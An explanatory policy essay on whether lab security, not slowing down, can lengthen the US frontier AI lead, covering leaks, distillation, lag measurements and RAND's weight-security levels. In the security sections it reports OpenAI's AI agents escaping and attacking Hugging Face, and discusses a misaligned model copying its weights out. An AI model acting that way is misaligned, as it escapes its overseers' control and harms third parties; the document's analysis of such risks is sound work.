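# Lengthening a Frontier AI Lead Through Security and Secrecy Instead of Slowing Down

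## What the proposal is and where it came from

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, which people in the field call frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of them American, are in front. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. Many researchers worry that stronger models could slip out of human control or help someone build a weapon, and that the work of preventing this is falling behind the work of making the models stronger. Slowing down is one remedy. Another leaves the speed alone and tries to stop the developers in front from losing their discoveries to the developers behind. The reasoning goes like this:

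1. Safety work takes time. Researchers have to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and fix it.
2. A developer has that time only while it is ahead. Once a rival has an equally capable model, the leader's caution no longer keeps the capability out of careless hands, and competition pushes the leader to hurry as well.
3. Leaks shorten the time, because a rival that can copy does not have to discover.
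4. So stopping leaks lengthens it.

The *frontier lead* is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. If the follower will match the leader's January model in July, the lead is six months. A *follower* is any company or country trying to catch up with the leader, as DeepSeek is with OpenAI. A lead is always in a particular capability, which writers often don't specify. A country could be a year behind in AI that writes software but level in AI that steers drones. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

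*Leakage* is anything that passes from the leader to a follower and speeds the follower up, such as a training recipe that an engineer takes to a rival. The *safety margin* is the time the leader can spend on safety work before a follower reaches the same capability. A six-month lead gives a margin of at most six months, and the leader may not use it. *Spending the lead* means slowing or stopping capability work while still ahead.

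Three things can leak from a leading AI developer to its rivals: model weights, algorithmic insights and outputs. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, as a thief could have done with the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Algorithmic insights* are techniques and know-how that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. One example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, published by DeepMind in 2022, which developers can use to work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. *Outputs* are whatever a model sends back to its users, such as a worked answer to a mathematics problem. A rival that collects enough outputs can train its own model on them, a practice called *distillation*. All three depend on *compute*, the computing power available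 for training, experiments and running models, such as a data centre full of Nvidia chips. A follower has to buy, rent or smuggle chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China through export controls.

Slowing down also takes two forms. A *pause* stops capability work, for example through an agreement by every company to train no stronger models for six months. *Pacing* means continuing that work at less than full speed. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the example of capping the compute that developers spend on research while they continue to deploy AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where pacing means that training continues but companies take the time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

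### Three versions of the proposal

People who want tighter security want it for different reasons, and the differences matter more than they seem to at first.

In one version of the proposal, developers continue at full speed but prevent leaks, and count the months this adds to their lead as time for safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, comes close to this. It recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, and it does not ask the leading companies to slow down. A larger lead is supposed to improve safety by reducing competitive pressure. The reasoning is that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pushed to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

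This version has a difficulty that is not obvious from the four steps. A lead delays followers from getting today's model, but it doesn't delay the leader's own next one. Suppose a developer is two years ahead and produces a much stronger model every six months. Its staff have two years before anyone else has the current model, but only six months before they have to cope with a new one. The two years are worth having if the danger is what a careless follower might do, but if the danger is the leader's own next model, they help only if somebody decides to wait.

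A second version accepts that point and treats security as a necessary preparation for slowing down. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American developers cannot currently withstand a state's hackers, and that the theft of a superhuman automated researcher would leave them with no lead to use for safety.

How much protection the leader needs depends on where the follower's progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff, and help from American models). They ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The more a follower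 depends on the leader rather than its own resources, the more it will slow when the leader does. They single out distillation among the derived sources because it plausibly matters a lot and looks fixable. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, which gives the country room for pacing. If he is right, the lead in chips could make a slowdown possible even where secrets leak.

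Security can also serve as a condition of an agreement with rivals. Anthropic's paper holds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead in capabilities. The company was already urging its rivals towards a form of AI arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). But a large US lead may also discourage China from negotiating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

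The version of the proposal to test is the one that uses security instead of slowing down. It offers more safety with no loss of speed, and if it works, nobody has to persuade a company to hold back a finished model or a rival government to sign an agreement.

### Aschenbrenner's "Lock Down the Labs"

The argument reached a wide audience through Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, a group studying how to control systems more capable than people. On 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, in which he forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as a person, as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing it for the online journal *Lawfare*, thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny. The chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", covers model weights and what Aschenbrenner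 called algorithmic secrets.

He considered protecting research secrets more urgent than protecting model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, and that weights would become decisive only when a model could do AI research by itself. But the methods for building such a model were already taking shape in 2024, at companies whose security he compared to that of random start-ups. He pointed to a Google employee who, according to the US indictment, had copied source files into Apple Notes, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

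His ranking rests on a calculation. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly a factor of three, each year. That compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four, so a country that kept two to four years of methods to itself would gain as much as it would from a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He estimated that export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods would cancel their effect. He also expected developers to run short of training text, and anyone without the new techniques for overcoming the shortage would be stuck however many chips they had.

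The calculation holds only if followers find few of the same methods on their own. Aschenbrenner expected this because the leading American developers had stopped publishing their advances and, in his view, were now making nearly all the progress at the frontier. But the number of years of separation used in the calculation is an assumption.

He then predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with foreseeing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and notes that DeepSeek had one, R1, by January 2025. Either a leak or capable engineers working from public hints could have let DeepSeek follow so quickly, and the date of R1 alone cannot settle which it was. The suspicion of theft persisted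 after the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national programme, asserts that all the American frontier labs are almost certainly penetrated, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of such a programme into the mainstream.

His main safety argument was that a healthy lead is "the necessary buffer that gives us margin to get AI safety right". He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, while one to two months would mean a breakneck arms race with no room for safety. To those who said strict security would slow research, he replied that it is better for the country to move at 90 percent speed and keep its lead than to lose the whole lead to theft. That argument compares a mild slowdown with the worst possible leak, and the real choice probably lies somewhere between them.

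Aschenbrenner's historical model was the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of their own and, with nothing to check it against, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner, following the historian Richard Rhodes, says this mistake doomed the German project. The case was unusually lucky, because the secret was the single result that would have exposed a rival's error.

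Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for locking down the labs, but he saw security as preparation for a slowdown and then a settlement, not as a replacement for slowing. In a companion chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that safety might well require a six-month delay in the middle of the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. He valued a lead because the United States could "cash in" parts of it for such purposes. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful while the race was tight, and proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that China would lose. He therefore did plan for an agreement, though only after one side had effectively won, so *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* overstates its complaint that he seems to ignore international coordination.

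### Who else wants a longer lead

Anthropic has become the most prominent corporate voice for extending the lead, though it puts chips first, whereas Aschenbrenner put secrets above chips. In testimony to the US Senate in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, spoke of the need to "maintain and extend America's lead" and named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant factor within American control (Chhabra 2025). The *2028* paper of May 2026 also puts compute first, and estimates that closing the loopholes in chip controls and curbing distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* calls seven of the paper's assumptions unfounded, beginning with the assumption that the competition must be decided within two years. It also points out that Amodei had already published a similar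 pair of scenarios in January 2025.

The company made its most specific public claim at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026. According to Seth (2026), *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. If the two low figures go together and the two high figures go together, distillation would have shortened the lead by six to nine months, or half. Chhabra added that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts involved in distillation each week.

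Anthropic sells access to the models it accuses others of copying, so rules that protect a national lead also protect its product. In June 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connected the company's appeal for government help against Alibaba with its coming sale of shares and with how well it could defend its position against Chinese competitors. However, since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned from China, which must cost it some sales. Its financial interest does not make Chhabra's estimate wrong. But the estimate needs support from people with less to gain, because it describes a world that never happened and Anthropic benefits if lawmakers believe it.

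A person can support keeping a lead without supporting AI development at full speed. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei now wants both a lead and a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause but calls for slowing development and keeping export controls on China.

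Whether security could lengthen the lead enough without any slowing down depends on how many months it would add and what drawbacks it would have. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both regard a lead of one to two years as enough to make a difference. Starting from Chhabra's six to nine months, security would have to add at least three months to reach one year, and as many as 18 to reach two. Security can also reduce the lead by slowing the leader's research. If it does so by 10 percent, the figure in Aschenbrenner's example, the leader loses a little over a month of progress every year, and closing the leaks has to set followers back by more than that before the lead grows. Other drawbacks, such as shutting out independent safety testers or alarming a rival government, are harder to measure in months.

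## How far ahead the leading developers are

Chhabra's figure of six to nine months is near the upper end of the estimates. In 2026, outside testers put leading Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. Their results differ mainly because they calculate the gap differently and test different abilities.

### Counting the months

A follower's lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's best score on a test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. He used the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, on 1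 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, making the lag 177 days.

The length of the lag depends on the end date used to measure it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, which gives a lag of 64 days. However, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that paying customers had access from 23 October, which gives 52 days. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, when it drops.

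Gaps in points swing the same way, and an estimate from the week a follower launches a model measures the gap at its smallest. Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to narrow the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. (Companies keep the weights of *closed* models to themselves and sell access.) Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points.

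Raschka's count also measures a past gap, whereas the frontier lead is how long Moonshot or anyone else will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with 368. Nobody can observe that yet. The count is a good guide to the lead if leader and follower improve at the same speed, but it is too low if the leader is faster and too high if the follower is faster.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. It uses data from METR, a group that measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months, which means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Closed models take 4.4 months to lengthen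 their tasks by that factor (5.5 × log₂ 1.74), but open-weight models take about 3.1 months (3.9 × log₂ 1.74). Counting back to when closed models were at the open-weight models' current level would therefore give a lag of more than four months, although open-weight models, at their present pace, need about three months to reach the closed models' current level.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

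Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index of general capability, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by three months on average, and in May 2026 that they lagged by four. The lag in cybersecurity is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

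In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap in hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025, so the lead of up to 10 months that people still quote is out of date. But while AISI's gap in hacking narrowed, Epoch's gap in general capability grew by a month.

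### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a web page. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks.

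Government testers got a very different result for hacking. A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) that used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The top American models averaged 76 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

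The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

The assessment doesn't convert these scores into months. In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the results as a lag of about six months in hacking. He put China six to eight months behind overall and repeated the White House's charge that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on data taken from American models.

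Results on the same simulated network can also support a shorter estimate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it three months later, in July, but succeeded in only one attempt out of 10, while the most capable closed models succeeded in six or seven. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that K3 had begun to solve long hacking tasks that closed models first solved in early 2026, but less reliably. Three months may be the better figure for misuse, since a criminal can run an attack 10 times and needs only one success, but a company that wants AI to do its research needs a model that usually succeeds.

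UK AISI / CAISI called their results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and tested nothing outside cybersecurity. A model can lead in web design while trailing in hacking, so the July headlines and the July assessment may both be right.

### Why the figures disagree

Several groups tested the same two Chinese models in the first half of 2026, so comparing their results shows how much the choice of test matters.

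| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| US government's general tests | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| British government's short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| British government's simulated networks | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

The top row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek trails the US frontier by eight months is reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index but further away in CAISI's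 evaluations.

The estimates disagree partly because of subject matter. An index that gives more weight to coding will favour a company that has concentrated on coding. A developer can also train its model on problems that resemble a well-known benchmark, which raises the score faster than the model's usefulness on other work and makes the lag look too short. Testers can limit this by using unpublished questions, and UK AISI / CAISI used some private tests alongside public ones. Such training might explain why DeepSeek's lag is so much longer in CAISI's tests, but so might the choice of tasks, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

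Other distortions make followers look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company did this before releasing the weights. A hacking test of K3.1 Pro would therefore partly reflect that decision, as well as Moonshot's technical ability.

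Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people quote them as the gap between China and the United States. This works fairly well because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though it leaves out Chinese models with private weights and counts Amazon's Ergo among the followers.

### What companies have not released

Public scores date a capability from the day a company releases a model, which can be months after the company finished training it. If both sides hold models back, the real lag is:

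real lag = public lag + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its model

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equal one in July and releases it in August. The Chinese company is six months behind, although the releases are only three months apart.

American and Chinese developers both hold models back. Froman noted in the summer of 2026 that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models to the public. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" China had very good private models, and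 called it arrogant to assume otherwise. American companies probably wait longer before release, which would make their real lead longer than the public one, though outsiders can't check by how much.

### The gap between American companies

A national lead of six months does not give any one company six months, because the leading American developers are close to each other. On the Intelligence Index, Willison's October figures put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all at 53, with only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 clearly ahead, at 58. 佘 described the three companies as taking turns at the top. In April 2026, the British testers saw some of their largest jumps ever in hacking ability, from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Raschka and Epoch compare open-weight models with closed ones, so their figures don't measure the gap between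 Anthropic and OpenAI, but scores this close suggest a gap of weeks in most abilities.

A company's safety margin depends on its lead over its nearest rival. For example, if Anthropic were six months ahead of Moonshot and one month ahead of OpenAI, and it stopped for three months to fix a dangerous model, OpenAI would pass it after one month. The United States would still have its six-month lead over China, but could use it for safety only if all the leading American companies paused together, which would take an agreement between them or a law. Keeping Chinese hackers out of Anthropic's files might extend the lead over China to nine months, but Anthropic would still be only one month ahead of OpenAI.

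The short gap puts pressure on Anthropic to hurry even if OpenAI is just as careful, because customers can switch to OpenAI as easily as to anyone else. Someone who trusts OpenAI to be that careful may still not mind the gap, since no careless company would get the model first.

### How much capability a month contains

A lead measured in months also doesn't show how different the two sides' models are. At the pace in Mozilla's report, the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a leader six months ahead can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower can. If progress became twice as fast, the same six-month lead would let the leader handle tasks about four and a half times as long as the follower's.

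A model can already succeed every time at a task that a model from a few months earlier always fails. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market by July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. Epoch's index shows no such acceleration up to spring 2026. The lag it measured was three months, or about seven points, in October 2025 and four months, or about eight points, in May 2026, which is roughly two points a month both times.

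AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems, before anyone can download the same hacking ability without safeguards. When AI progress speeds up, defenders have to prepare for a bigger jump in the same number of weeks. AI will also speed up part of their work, since it can write some of the repairs and run some of the tests. But a hospital still has to find a night when it can shut down its computers to install the repair, and a regulator still has to read the test results before making a decision.

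## Protecting model weights from theft

A weights file holds the result of training, the most expensive step in building a model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A follower that copies the file avoids that cost and the months of experiments and data collection before training. It can also use the model however it likes, because the developer cannot close its account or monitor its queries.

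### What the thief still lacks

A thief needs very little besides the weights file to use a stolen model. RAND lists two other requirements, the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into) and chips to run the model. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and a thief may be able to work it out from the file. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* adds the harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act on a computer.

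How much a shortage of chips matters depends on what the thief wants to do. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a million words cost less than $7. A criminal gang could easily afford that. A government that wanted 100,000 copies of the model to work as AI researchers, each producing a million words a day, would pay about $240 million a year at the same price. It could find the money, but it would also need enough chips, and export controls might keep it from getting them.

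The file also doesn't contain the methods for building the next model. A thief can train the stolen model further, or train other models on an unlimited number of its outputs. But the weights don't show how the developer chose its training data or which experiments failed. The thief needs its own researchers to work that out, or has to steal the research methods too.

A theft therefore removes the lead once. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when a follower steals its newest model. The lead falls to zero that day, or as soon as the follower has the model running. What happens next depends on how fast each side moves:

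- If the follower progresses at half the leader's speed, the leader is six months ahead again after six months.
- If the follower progresses at 80 percent of the leader's speed, the same recovery takes two years. By then the leader has made 24 months of progress and the follower 19.2, and the follower needs another six months to cover the remaining 4.8.
- If both progress equally fast, the lead never comes back.

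The stolen model could also speed up the follower's own progress, especially if the model can do AI research. But the follower may not get the leader's newest model. If it steals the model on sale while the leader has an internal model that is four months more advanced, the leader is still four months ahead.

### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes along a continuum of skill and resources. Each security level (SL) is named for the class of attacker that a developer at that level can probably stop.

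| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put limited effort into any one target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is large even though the attackers are the same governments. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. China could justify that effort for a model that automates AI research. SL3 may keep a model away from most criminals, but a country that wants to protect its lead from another country needs SL4 or SL5.

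Most protections restrict who and what can reach a model's weights. A developer can start by keeping fewer copies and letting fewer employees read them. Most employees who use a model never need to read its weights, so they can work through an interface that returns the model's answers but does not let anyone copy the weights. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring how people use a model may be possible only if its weights stay in a few data centres, and rivals might want such monitoring under an agreement.

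Isolation works well because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a written answer takes up a few kilobytes. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take almost four months to get out.

A company that sells access to its model would find it hard to stay within such a limit. Sending 100 million customers 2,000 words each per day amounts to about 1.2 terabytes a day, more than the whole file in the example. The draft standard avoids the problem by cutting the network off from the outside world and using it only for training and internal work. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own research, which would earn more from using its best model than from selling it. A developer could therefore give SL5 protection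 to an in-house model and weaker protection to the model it sells.

Other protections cover the hardware and the staff. The draft standard calls for AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, so someone who has taken over the rest of the computer still can't read them. It sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those who work most closely with the weights. It also bars anyone from working alone in the most sensitive areas.

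Many of the same measures could also stop a model from copying itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of disloyal insider, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it. Weight security therefore has some safety value even if no rival is trying to steal the weights.

### Where developers stand in 2026

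Outside estimates put the leading developers two or more levels below SL5. Thiergart guessed in her talk *Security* that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk by a former Anthropic security employee, puts them at SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. These estimates roughly agree, but they are informed guesses. Companies don't publish their security levels, partly because attackers would like to know them.

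Some AI companies have promised to protect their model weights from theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that most such efforts are voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to follow RAND's recommendations once its models show certain dangerous abilities. The developer also says it will make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but gives no date for protection against states. The reviewers scored this part of the framework at 0 percent for measurable security targets because it contained no numbers. Anthropic has said that it ultimately plans to protect its weights from states. But a company can revise its own policy, and it may cross a danger threshold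 before the matching security is ready.

Attackers have breached OpenAI at least twice. In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In May 2026, attackers who had tampered with widely used software packages got into two employees' devices. They copied credentials and could access some internal code, though OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its core intellectual property (Windows Report, *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*).

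Two months later, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They earned $6,500 under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛* (张) reports that they took over an employee's account and got into the company's main code repository, which people familiar with it said contains algorithmic secrets but no model weights. OpenAI said the researchers had read only a limited amount. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the company fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, partly because its own AI agents had earlier escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

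Hacktron's chief technology officer described the team as three ordinary people with AI subscriptions, far fewer resources than 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars. The break-in suggests that OpenAI's code had weaker protection than SL3 in July 2026. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because OpenAI may guard them separately and the researchers stopped before checking whether it does.

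Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. RAND mentions earlier leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, but these don't contradict this because the developers had already shared the files with outsiders. The two OpenAI break-ins of 2026 don't change the finding either.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a government that steals weights has every reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion within months, but the public learned of it from the press more than a year later. The lag of Chinese models is perhaps better evidence that no theft has occurred. If a Chinese company had stolen a frontier model and released it under its own name, the gap should have briefly closed, but testers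 in 2026 still measured a lag of two to eight months. However, a government could use a stolen model in secret without affecting any public test.

Attackers are also improving, so a developer has to strengthen its defences just to stay at the same level of security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, but a company that could stop a criminal group last year may no longer be able to if the group has since gained the skills of a state agency.

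### How long SL5 would take

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 will require up to five years of research and development. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft standard, wants developers to have the slow parts of that work ready by 2028 or 2029, so that they could reach full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

Hardware security takes longer to improve than measures such as removing an employee's access, because a company can't add a security feature to a chip it already owns. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that AI developers have to approach chipmakers while a chip's design can still be changed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and Nvidia's security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Some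 of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *Implications of the AI security gap* cites RAND's call for a new kind of device that would hold a model's weights and let users run the model without extracting them.

Secure buildings also take a long time because a developer has to plan their protections before construction. The draft standard adapts the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the standard's limit on data leaving an enclave may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. A company that already trains this way might have to redesign its training.

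Some problems may remain even after the chips and buildings are ready. Private companies can't investigate employees as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether their checks would be enough. No one has a reliable way to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks.

Governments could also try to deter theft, and deterrence doesn't require new chips. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, ahead of hardware that protects weights during use (fourth) and a tamper-proof module to store them (eighth). Employees of Irregular, which sells security testing, co-wrote the paper, but deterrence is a job for governments and would bring the firm little business.

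Developers may not reach SL5 until after they have built the models that most need it. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and Amodei's statement that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor by itself. If those forecasts are right, a developer could be able to build such a model a year before it could protect the model from a state. The developer would then have to risk theft or delay building the model.

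### The expected cost of a theft

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much weight security is worth:

expected loss per year = yearly chance of theft × share of the lead removed × length of the lead

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that a follower steals the leader's newest model, and that the theft would erase the entire six-month lead. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1 × 6 = 1.8 months. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of theft. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

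| Yearly chance of theft | Half of a 6-month lead lost | All of a 6-month lead lost | All of a 12-month lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 30% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |

The middle column assumes that the thief has enough chips and gets the newest model. If it gets an older model, the left-hand column is more accurate. In either case, the loss can't be larger than the lead, so a leader six months ahead can lose at most six months. Gekker and colleagues warn that theft could erase years of advantage, which may be true of the money and work behind a model, but not of a lead that short. Weight security becomes more valuable as the lead grows, so it complements anything else that lengthens the lead, such as chip controls.

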